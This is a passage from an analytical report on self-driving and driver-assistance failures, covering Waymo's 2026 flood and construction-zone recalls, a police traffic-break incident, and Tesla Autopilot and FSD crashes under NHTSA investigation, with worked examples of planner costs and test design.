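Engineers could have found the fault behind Waymo's recall without all this physics. The car had detected the water, so they could have given the planning software a flooded lane on a 40 mph road and checked whether the car stopped before entering it. The test would have had to count entering the water as a failure. In a simulator without depth or current, the car would drive through the water and out the other side, and that run would pass if the only requirements were no collision and a completed trip.

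### Weather limits and the floods in Atlanta

Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drive. On 20 April, after the car was lost, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the whole fleet's operating limits, excluding more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. A company statement in Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) described the result as limited access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur.

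Waymo had used weather limits before, pausing its Bay Area service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. Such limits can take effect within hours and need no new driving software. They reduce the number of floods the cars encounter but don't change how a car responds to one.

That weakness became apparent in Atlanta, Georgia, on 20 May. Heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded streets so quickly that several ordinary cars were submerged, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory. One empty Waymo car needed recovery, and the water delayed "a handful" of others.

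One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, rode in a Waymo car that got stuck three times. It first pulled over into a flooded church parking lot, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself. It got stuck again under a bridge, where it took the right lane although the water was shallower in the left lane and other cars were getting through. An agent reversed it out again. Her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half hours.

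Her account suggests that the problem was wider than the recalled defect. The recall describes a car that detects the danger on a higher-speed road and slows down, whereas she describes one that entered water in a church parking lot at normal speed. That car probably either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. Waymo would need to improve perception as well as planning to prevent both kinds of failure.

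Limits based on weather forecasts also don't cover floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to one.

By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists them as Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Some pauses were precautions, as Tolomia (2026) reported that Waymo had stopped service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms.

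San Antonio's passengers waited longest for rides to resume. Texas Public Radio expected service to return in mid-May, in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but it did not return until September, according to Karlis's *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (2026). In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

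### Stopped cars in San Francisco and the missing final remedy

Before rides resumed in San Antonio, Waymo updated its software to detect floodwater better and reroute the car, and adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

A storm in San Francisco on 18 November tested these changes. The city centre received 2.31 inches (59 millimetres) of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor said at least five still got stuck on flooded streets. Remote staff took half an hour to move one passenger's car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service shortly after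 11 a.m.

At least one of these cars made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. Water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. Stopping was safer for the car than driving into deep water, but it made the traffic jam worse. The new software may have made the cars more cautious, though Waymo has not said so, and other cars that day were standing in the water.

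A test for flooded roads therefore needs at least two versions of the same street, one with deep water and one with a shallow puddle. The car should stop or turn back at the deep water and keep going through the puddle. In both versions, it should leave a passable lane open for other traffic.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service again on 23 November, this time before the next storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Seven months after the San Antonio event, Waymo's main protection against severe flooding was still to keep its cars off the road.

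Waymo has not publicly announced a final remedy for the recall. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing one. No such report had been found by early December 2026, although Waymo may have filed one that is not yet easy to find. The software changes reported in September could be part of the remedy, but Waymo has not said so. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does describe a software remedy for Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones.

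## Closed freeway lanes and construction zones

In April and May 2026, 13 driverless Waymo cars entered construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Waymo updated the fleet's software to fix the problem, which had led to a recall. But from 1 October to 9 November, its cars entered construction zones 11 more times, again driving into closed lanes. California then barred the cars from its freeways.

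### Thirteen entries in spring 2026

One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones, according to the company's first filing with NHTSA for recall 26E035. Waymo describes these zones as pre-planned, so a car with up-to-date information about closures could in principle have avoided the ramps without recognising a sign. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures.

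On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area were driving beside a lane closed off with cones and crossed into it through the gaps between the cones.

Elliot Slade was probably in one of these cars, since he posted about his trip on 19 May. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he said he was riding home from San Mateo with his fiancée. Lanes were merging in crowded traffic when the car moved into the construction lane and accelerated, with signs, flashing lights and police ahead. He estimated that it sped up for about 20 seconds and reached 70 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier van scenario, a car needs 97 metres to stop from that speed, six times as far as from 25 mph. The couple heard from a Waymo representative only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

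Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo also refers in the filing to "other events" that it does not describe, so the full number may be higher than 13.

### How software could choose the gap between the cones

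Waymo left the cause field blank in this filing too, but its description of the defect gives two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to unrecognised signs. For the Bay Area entries, it joins the two reasons with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many of those entries had each cause.

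Planning software often gives each possible path a penalty score and takes the path with the lowest score. Waymo has not published its method, so the numbers in this example are invented. A robotaxi is travelling at 65 mph next to a closed lane when a truck on its other side starts to drift towards it. Hitting the truck, or anything in the closed lane, adds 100 points to a path's score. A rear-end collision adds 50, and entering a closed lane adds 1.

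| Path | Chance of a collision | Expected cost of collisions | Cost of entering the closed lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 5% with the truck | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Brake hard | 1% with the truck, 4% from behind | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Move between the cones | 0.1% with something in the closed lane | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The car's planner ranks the path between the cones best. A car 2 metres wide that moves sideways at 2 metres per second crosses the line of cones in one second and travels 29 metres along the road in that time, so cones 40 metres apart would leave enough room for it to pass through.

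If engineers raise the cost of entering a closed lane from 1 to 10, the same path costs 10.1 and the car brakes instead. But the software can apply that cost only to the extent that it recognises the closure. If it estimates the probability that the lane is closed at *q*, the path between the cones costs

0.1 + 10*q*

This total is less than the cost of braking whenever *q* is below 29%. At *q* = 10%, it is again 1.1, and the car drives through the gap just as it did when the cost was set too low, so an observer could not tell the two errors apart.

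The 0.1% chance of a collision may also be too low. If the software calculates it only from objects it has detected, the estimate leaves out a worker hidden behind a truck or a trench further along. Cones are placed to warn drivers of such dangers before they come into view, so the penalty for entering the lane has to account for hidden dangers even when the lane looks empty.

An empty lane behind cones might be the safest place for the robotaxi if the truck were otherwise certain to hit it, although a complete ban on closed lanes would be simpler. Once in the lane, the car should slow down and look for a way out. Waymo wrote that its cars could instead drive through the zone "at speed". Software that had not recognised the closure might have treated the lane as an ordinary empty lane. Returning through the cones would also have meant merging into a crowded lane, which has its own risks.

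Construction is common on freeways, so Waymo had very probably simulated it before offering freeway rides. A simulation with cones and light traffic could still have missed the ranking error, because the car would have had no reason to leave its lane. So could one with a drifting truck and no cones, because moving aside would have counted as correct. Engineers needed to simulate the cones and the truck together, and to require more than "no contact" for a pass. By Waymo's account, none of the spring or autumn entries involved a collision, so all of them would have passed a test that required only "no contact".

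### The June update and the return to freeways

Waymo's amended NHTSA filing of 2 July describes changes that address both errors. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be inside a zone. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

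Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, and finished updating the cars on 29 June. Some cars therefore still had the old software when freeway driving resumed, though Waymo may have kept them off freeways.

Waymo resumed freeway rides for passengers in Phoenix on 29 July. Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the Bay Area was due to follow within days. Waymo has not explained what its cars did on freeways in the nearly five weeks before 29 July. It may have used them to check the new software without the public on board.

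Company officials said the work during the pause included software upgrades, simulation and testing, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. They did not say how many closures the tests contained or what counted as a pass.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The autumn dates come from different sources, and two of them involve groups of three cars.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
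|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo, in recall 26E086 |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame | California DMV |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 | California DMV and California Highway Patrol |
| 9 November | Three more entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo, in recall 26E086 |

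*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the DMV's dates, and Rivers gives the counts from the recall. If both are right, the three cars near Burlingame are among the first eight, and the three from 9 November are a separate group. It is unclear whether the car at the traffic break is also among the eight.

Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce how often its cars encountered freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Cars had also entered closed areas again after the April measures. Keeping cars away from known closures does not help if the company does not know about a closure, or if the crew sets it up earlier or further along the road than planned.

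### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, highway patrol cars slow down and spread out or weave across all the lanes, which holds traffic behind them while somebody clears the road ahead. On 6 November, officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be removed. A driverless Waymo car tried to pass them, and several officers blocked it with their cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The robotaxi then stayed back with the other traffic.

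Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates before an officer swerves into the gap. Rivers adds that the robotaxi drove briefly on the shoulder. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes it as speeding, but the footage is poor evidence of that, because Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, reports that at least one circulating copy was labelled as sped up.

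A traffic break can look to driving software like slow traffic with an empty road beyond it, which is normally a good reason to overtake. Suppose a patrol car is weaving across four lanes at 20 mph, moving sideways at 2 metres per second, and a robotaxi is 30 metres behind it at 45 mph. The robotaxi would draw level in less than three seconds, while the patrol car would take about five and a half seconds to cross from one edge of the road to the other. When the patrol car is on the far right, the left lane is therefore open long enough for the robotaxi to pass.

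The robotaxi has to recognise that the patrol car's weaving is an instruction to stay behind. Predicting the patrol car's path more accurately would not solve this, because the robotaxi might correctly calculate that it could get through. Flashing lights alone do not convey the instruction, since drivers often move over and pass a patrol car stopped on the shoulder with its lights on. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point about the freeway incidents in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), saying that automated vehicles can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

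The June update probably did not cover this situation. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but officers running a traffic break hold cars back before they reach the hazard. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had simulated traffic breaks. A simulation in which patrol cars keep to their lanes would not reproduce one. Jalopnik calls the manoeuvre common in California, so rarity would be a weak reason to leave it out.

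### California's order and the second recall

On 11 November, the California DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing. Waymo may no longer operate or test driverless cars on any freeway in the state, but the cars can still use surface streets. The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. It also stressed that the latest incidents came after the corrective actions that followed 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

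Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, although the order did not apply there. Kelety reported that Waymo was continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV and the company made the restrictions public on 17 November.

Two days later, Waymo filed the freeway recall, 26E086, along with the recall over police hand signals. The freeway recall covers 4,488 cars, including those with the sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. In a statement reported by The Straits Times, Waymo attributed the recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

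Koopman told The New York Times, in comments that WFTV reprinted, that the order was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and that this was good. He expected the loss of airport trips to hurt Waymo most. That gives the company a commercial reason to return quickly, which makes it more important for someone outside the company to review the evidence first.

### What the absence of collisions shows

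Waymo responded to the order by saying that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It also called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from the spring entries either, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

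Nobody has contradicted the company on this, but 24 entries are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The rule assumes that the entries were independent, but five cars entered zones in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, probably in similar conditions on each day.

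This also makes "isolated" a doubtful description, because the cars share their software. Several robotaxis entering a closed lane in one night are more dangerous to workers there than the same number spread over a year, because another car may arrive before anyone has fixed the cones or reached the company.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. At the time of the June recall, federal data listed only four incidents with Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none in a construction zone. The six times the cars had entered construction zones were not counted because they had not caused a crash.

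### How well Waymo validated the June fix

The June update did not reliably keep the cars out of closed lanes. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which is nearly the same pace. But the fleet had grown in between, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so these counts are not enough to tell whether the failure rate fell. That would also require the number of closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

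A fairly thorough test could have missed the remaining failures. If the cars encountered closed lanes 2,000 times a week in the autumn, eleven entries into them in 40 days would mean about one failure per 1,000 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 encounters would have had only a 26% chance of exposing a failure, and a test would have needed about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance. Real freeway driving in June and July might not have included that many encounters, but a simulator could run them quickly.

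The variety of closures tested matters more than the number of runs. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure, which suggests that its layout, lighting or traffic made the error much more likely than at an average closure. If the test set contained no closure like it, 3,000 runs past other closures could all have succeeded. Waymo's engineers probably reconstructed the spring entries and checked that the new software stayed out of the closures. As with Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, success in those reconstructions would have been weak evidence that the software would stay out of other closures.

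The simulator may also have made closures too easy to recognise. In the earlier example, if the simulator labels the lane as closed in the data it sends to the planning software, *q* is always 100% and the car brakes in every run. On a real freeway at night, with cones knocked over or partly hidden by trucks, *q* might be 10%, and the car would drive through. The simulated test would confirm that engineers had corrected the ranking of hazards, but it would not check whether the cars could recognise the closure.

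A later software release may also have weakened the June fix. This could explain why the published accounts of the second recall mention no entries between 25 June and 1 October. But few cars may have been using freeways during the gradual return, or Waymo may have counted only from October. Waymo could check for a regression by running the June version and later releases on recordings from the autumn closures.

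Of these possibilities, it seems most likely that Waymo tested too narrow a set of closures, because cars entered zones again after the company had identified the danger, changed the software and tested it. Waymo had also planned for the update to fail sometimes, since the update made cars slow down once they detected that they might be inside a zone. In November, Waymo said that cars may continue driving in a closed lane, which suggests that this second safeguard did not always get them out, although it may have reduced their speed.

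The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The reported conditions do not include a minimum number of closures or a maximum failure rate. The most convincing evidence would come from closures that the engineers had not used while writing the fix. Waymo's specialists could record new closures on their test drives, and the company could set some recordings aside until the software was finished. In each run, the car should stay out of the closed lane unless entering it is the only way to avoid a worse collision. If it does enter, it should slow down and leave safely.

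## Tesla driver assistance in low visibility and with crossing trucks

Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, and so did a Tesla. Just before midnight on 13 October, the Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed part of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the 22-year-old driver reportedly admitted to being asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact.

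Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, like Tesla's older Autopilot. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so a crash usually happens only when the software mishandles a situation and the driver does not correct it in time. For example, if the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of these errors, there is one crash per million miles. If engineers then reduce the errors to one every 100,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the software and catch only 90% of its errors, the crash rate stays the same. A simulation of the software alone therefore cannot show how safe such a car is.

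### Two cars that drove under crossing trucks

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a refrigerated semitrailer on a highway near Williston, Florida, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The truck was turning left across the car's lanes. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. He had set Autopilot to 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to New Equipment Digest. In NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007*, Habib reported that the car's automatic emergency braking neither warned Brown nor braked, and that Brown did not brake or steer.

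A very similar crash killed another driver in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm at 11 mph to cross the highway, and a Tesla Model 3 hit its trailer just behind the midpoint, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet (512 metres). Levin (2019) puts the car's speed at the time of the crash at about 68 mph, and the limit was 55 mph. The driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost all of the last eight seconds, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan’s Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*.

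Earlier braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed. If the truck held its speed and its front was about 14 metres past the point of impact when the car hit the trailer, the truck entered the car's path about 2.8 seconds before the collision. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier van scenario, a car that responded at that moment would have slowed to less than 20 mph by the time it reached the trailer. An attentive driver could have started braking sooner, as the truck approached the lane.

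### Why the software did not treat the trailer as an obstacle

Automatic emergency braking of that generation was designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. Its camera software was built to detect the backs of vehicles. A trailer seen from the side has a different shape, a long rectangle raised above the road with the road visible underneath. A pale trailer also has little contrast against a bright sky.

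Both cars also had forward radar, which Tesla did not start removing until 2021. Radar measures how fast an object approaches along the line of sight. A trailer crossing at a right angle has no speed of its own in that direction, so its echo resembles that of a bridge or an overhead sign. A car that braked for every such echo would often brake for signs and bridges, so engineers commonly programmed the software to ignore these echoes unless the camera confirmed an obstacle.

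A radar could tell a trailer from an overhead sign by its height, but the radars of the time measured height poorly. At 100 metres, a sign 5.5 metres above the road is about 3 degrees above a radar in the bumper, and the middle of a trailer's side is about 1 degree above it. A radar that can only separate objects at least 5 degrees apart cannot tell them apart at that distance. At 30 metres, the angles are about 9 and 4 degrees, so the radar can distinguish them, but a car travelling at 74 mph needs 108 metres to stop. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from either crash.

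Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering mainly for limited-access highways, where ramps and bridges keep crossing traffic away. A test programme confined to such roads could reasonably leave out crossing trucks, but it would miss drivers who use the system elsewhere, as both of these drivers did. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Delray Beach crash. The contributing factors it listed were Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving, and Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for.

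Of those two, the lack of a restriction matters more for Delray Beach, because Autopilot was on for only ten seconds before that crash. Brown had 37 minutes in which reminders to hold the wheel might have worked. Preventing Autopilot from starting on roads with crossing traffic would have addressed both crashes.

The crash recurred largely because Tesla kept allowing drivers to use Autopilot on such roads. In October 2021, the NTSB was still criticising the company for not complying with the board's 2017 recommendations (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential*). The board could not force Tesla to comply. The NTSB also listed operating limits and driver monitoring among the safety issues in another fatal Tesla crash, in which the car's battery caught fire. In August 2025, a Florida jury also found Tesla partly responsible, at 33%, for a different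 Autopilot crash from 2019, and a federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million six months later.

### Parked emergency vehicles and the 2023 recall

A system that ignores most stationary radar echoes also has difficulty detecting parked fire engines and police cars. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. It began with 11 crashes and covered about 765,000 cars. Robotaxis have also caused problems at emergency scenes, mostly by blocking the crews.

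Tesla improved Autopilot's detection of emergency vehicles with a software update soon afterwards. NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall for the update, according to Carrier Management. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response to the investigation, so the public could not learn from it what the company had tested.

The investigation began with 11 crashes, but NHTSA eventually linked driver inattention and weak warnings to hundreds of crashes and dozens of deaths, according to *Tesla autopilot nhtsa recall crash data request*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for 2,031,220 vehicles, on the grounds that Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

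According to Digital Trends, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering feature simpler to switch on and off, added checks, and allowed the car to suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes addressed the driver's part in the problem and would not make the software recognise a parked fire engine sooner.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 in April 2024 because updated cars had crashed and its own tests of them had raised concerns. At least 20 Teslas crashed with Autopilot engaged between the recall and early May 2024, or about one a week. The update therefore did not end the crashes, but judging whether it reduced them would require the miles driven on Autopilot before and after. Tesla received the agency's questions on 7 May 2024 and had until 4 September to finish one of its answers, according to NHTSA (2024). A timeline Digital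 Trends published in late 2026 still lists no result for the query.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which FSD had been driving in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars, a Model Y, had killed a pedestrian, and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The table compares the figures in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) with those from March 2026. The later crash and injury figures come from NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and the later vehicle count comes from its opening document for the engineering analysis, which has the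 same title.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered by the investigation | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |

The injury figures for March 2026 are inconsistent because they list two crashes with injuries but only one injured person. NHTSA may have also counted the fatal crash as an injury crash, though it had not done so in 2024. News reports differ because they use different rows. The documents support at least one death and one injury, and possibly a second injury. The 3.2 million figure is the number of cars equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed.

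The engineering analysis also covers newer cars, up to the 2026 model year. NHTSA said it would examine six more recent incidents that might be related. If all six prove relevant, the count will rise to 15.

The count of nine crashes may still be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla's answers, not from crash reports or the media. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit of numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so a report filed months after a crash is not necessarily a violation.

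Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either redacted or requests for redaction. One of Tesla's answers is missing because the company claimed confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight more.

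### Why the warnings came too late

When Tesla began to rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detector, software meant to alert the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

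Detecting poor visibility is hard because a camera blinded by glare returns a picture with nothing in it instead of an error, and that picture can look like an empty road. Software that warns only when it loses track of a car will not warn about a car it never detected. The detector has to recognise that the picture is bad, from signs such as washed-out areas or lane markings that fade too soon.

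The alert also has to come early. Exponent assumed in the Cruise case that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 127 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 4.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 80 metres, an alert triggered by the obstacle would come too late at that speed. The car would have to warn the driver when it enters the fog, or slow to about 43 mph.

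Early warnings bring more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. The driver then gets about ten false alarms for every correct one and may learn to ignore them. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting the detector to trigger only in thicker fog, but this delays the warning. If visibility falls steadily from 300 to 50 metres over 20 seconds, a detector set to 80 metres would trigger almost ten seconds later than one set to 200.

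Tesla has not published its thresholds. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false detections of poor visibility and whether the system had missed more real cases as a result.

Tesla began to develop an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Those three crashes might still have happened, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. By contrast, Uber's rewritten software avoided the Tempe crash when the company simulated it again. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had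 it.

Drivers also need to know when not to use the system. A robotaxi company sets its cars' operating limits, but an FSD driver decides whether to use it in fog. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers in the first four crashes might not have realised that this choice was theirs. Tesla's marketing makes the misunderstanding more likely. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

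Sun glare can weaken driver monitoring as well as the cameras that watch the road. Tesla's driver monitoring uses a cabin camera to track the driver's face and eyes, but according to the owner's manual, it does not activate if sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its letter of 2 July 2026, the agency asked for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports. It wrote that the document appeared relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

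The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. That is plausible, but Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* correctly notes that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Tesla's test records would be more informative, because they could show whether the company compared designs with and without radar in fog or glare before it removed radar.

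In the letter, NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the detector's training, validation and test data contain. It asked for comparisons between software versions and asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term often used in the company's internal documents as a measure of performance. If older cars with radar handled conditions in which camera-only cars later failed, removing radar caused a regression in the ordinary sense.

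Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions. The agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No finding, recall or public version of "Radar Saves Us" had appeared by early December 2026. The investigation is still within the agency's 18-month target for an engineering analysis, which runs until September 2027.

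### The dispute over cameras, radar and lidar

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that a good camera system is safer without radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too.

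The argument about noise has some merit. If radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on. Acting on a false radar echo makes the car brake unnecessarily, but disregarding radar in these conflicts makes it useless. The cars in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes both had radar, and it did not prevent either driver's death.

In glare, however, the camera is less reliable than radar. If one sensor misses one stopped vehicle in ten, the other misses one in five, and the misses are independent, a car that responds to either sensor misses only one in 50. The car also responds to false alarms from both, but the software can limit these by giving radar more weight when the camera image is poor. The software must recognise a poor image to do this, so a car with radar would still need the degradation detector.

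In private messages quoted by Electrek, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but maintained that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did. Such radar is now widely available, and it separates objects by height much better than older radar, which reduces the problem of confusing trailers with overhead signs.

The comparison with human eyes is a weaker argument because it shows at most that cameras could be enough in principle, not that Tesla's cameras are. People can also lower a sun visor or slow down when they cannot see, and they still crash in fog.

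Jalopnik's claim that low visibility hardly affects radar and lidar is broadly right for radar, whose waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide. But fog and dust scatter lidar's light much as they scatter the light that reaches a camera. Lidar would help more in glare, because it supplies its own light.

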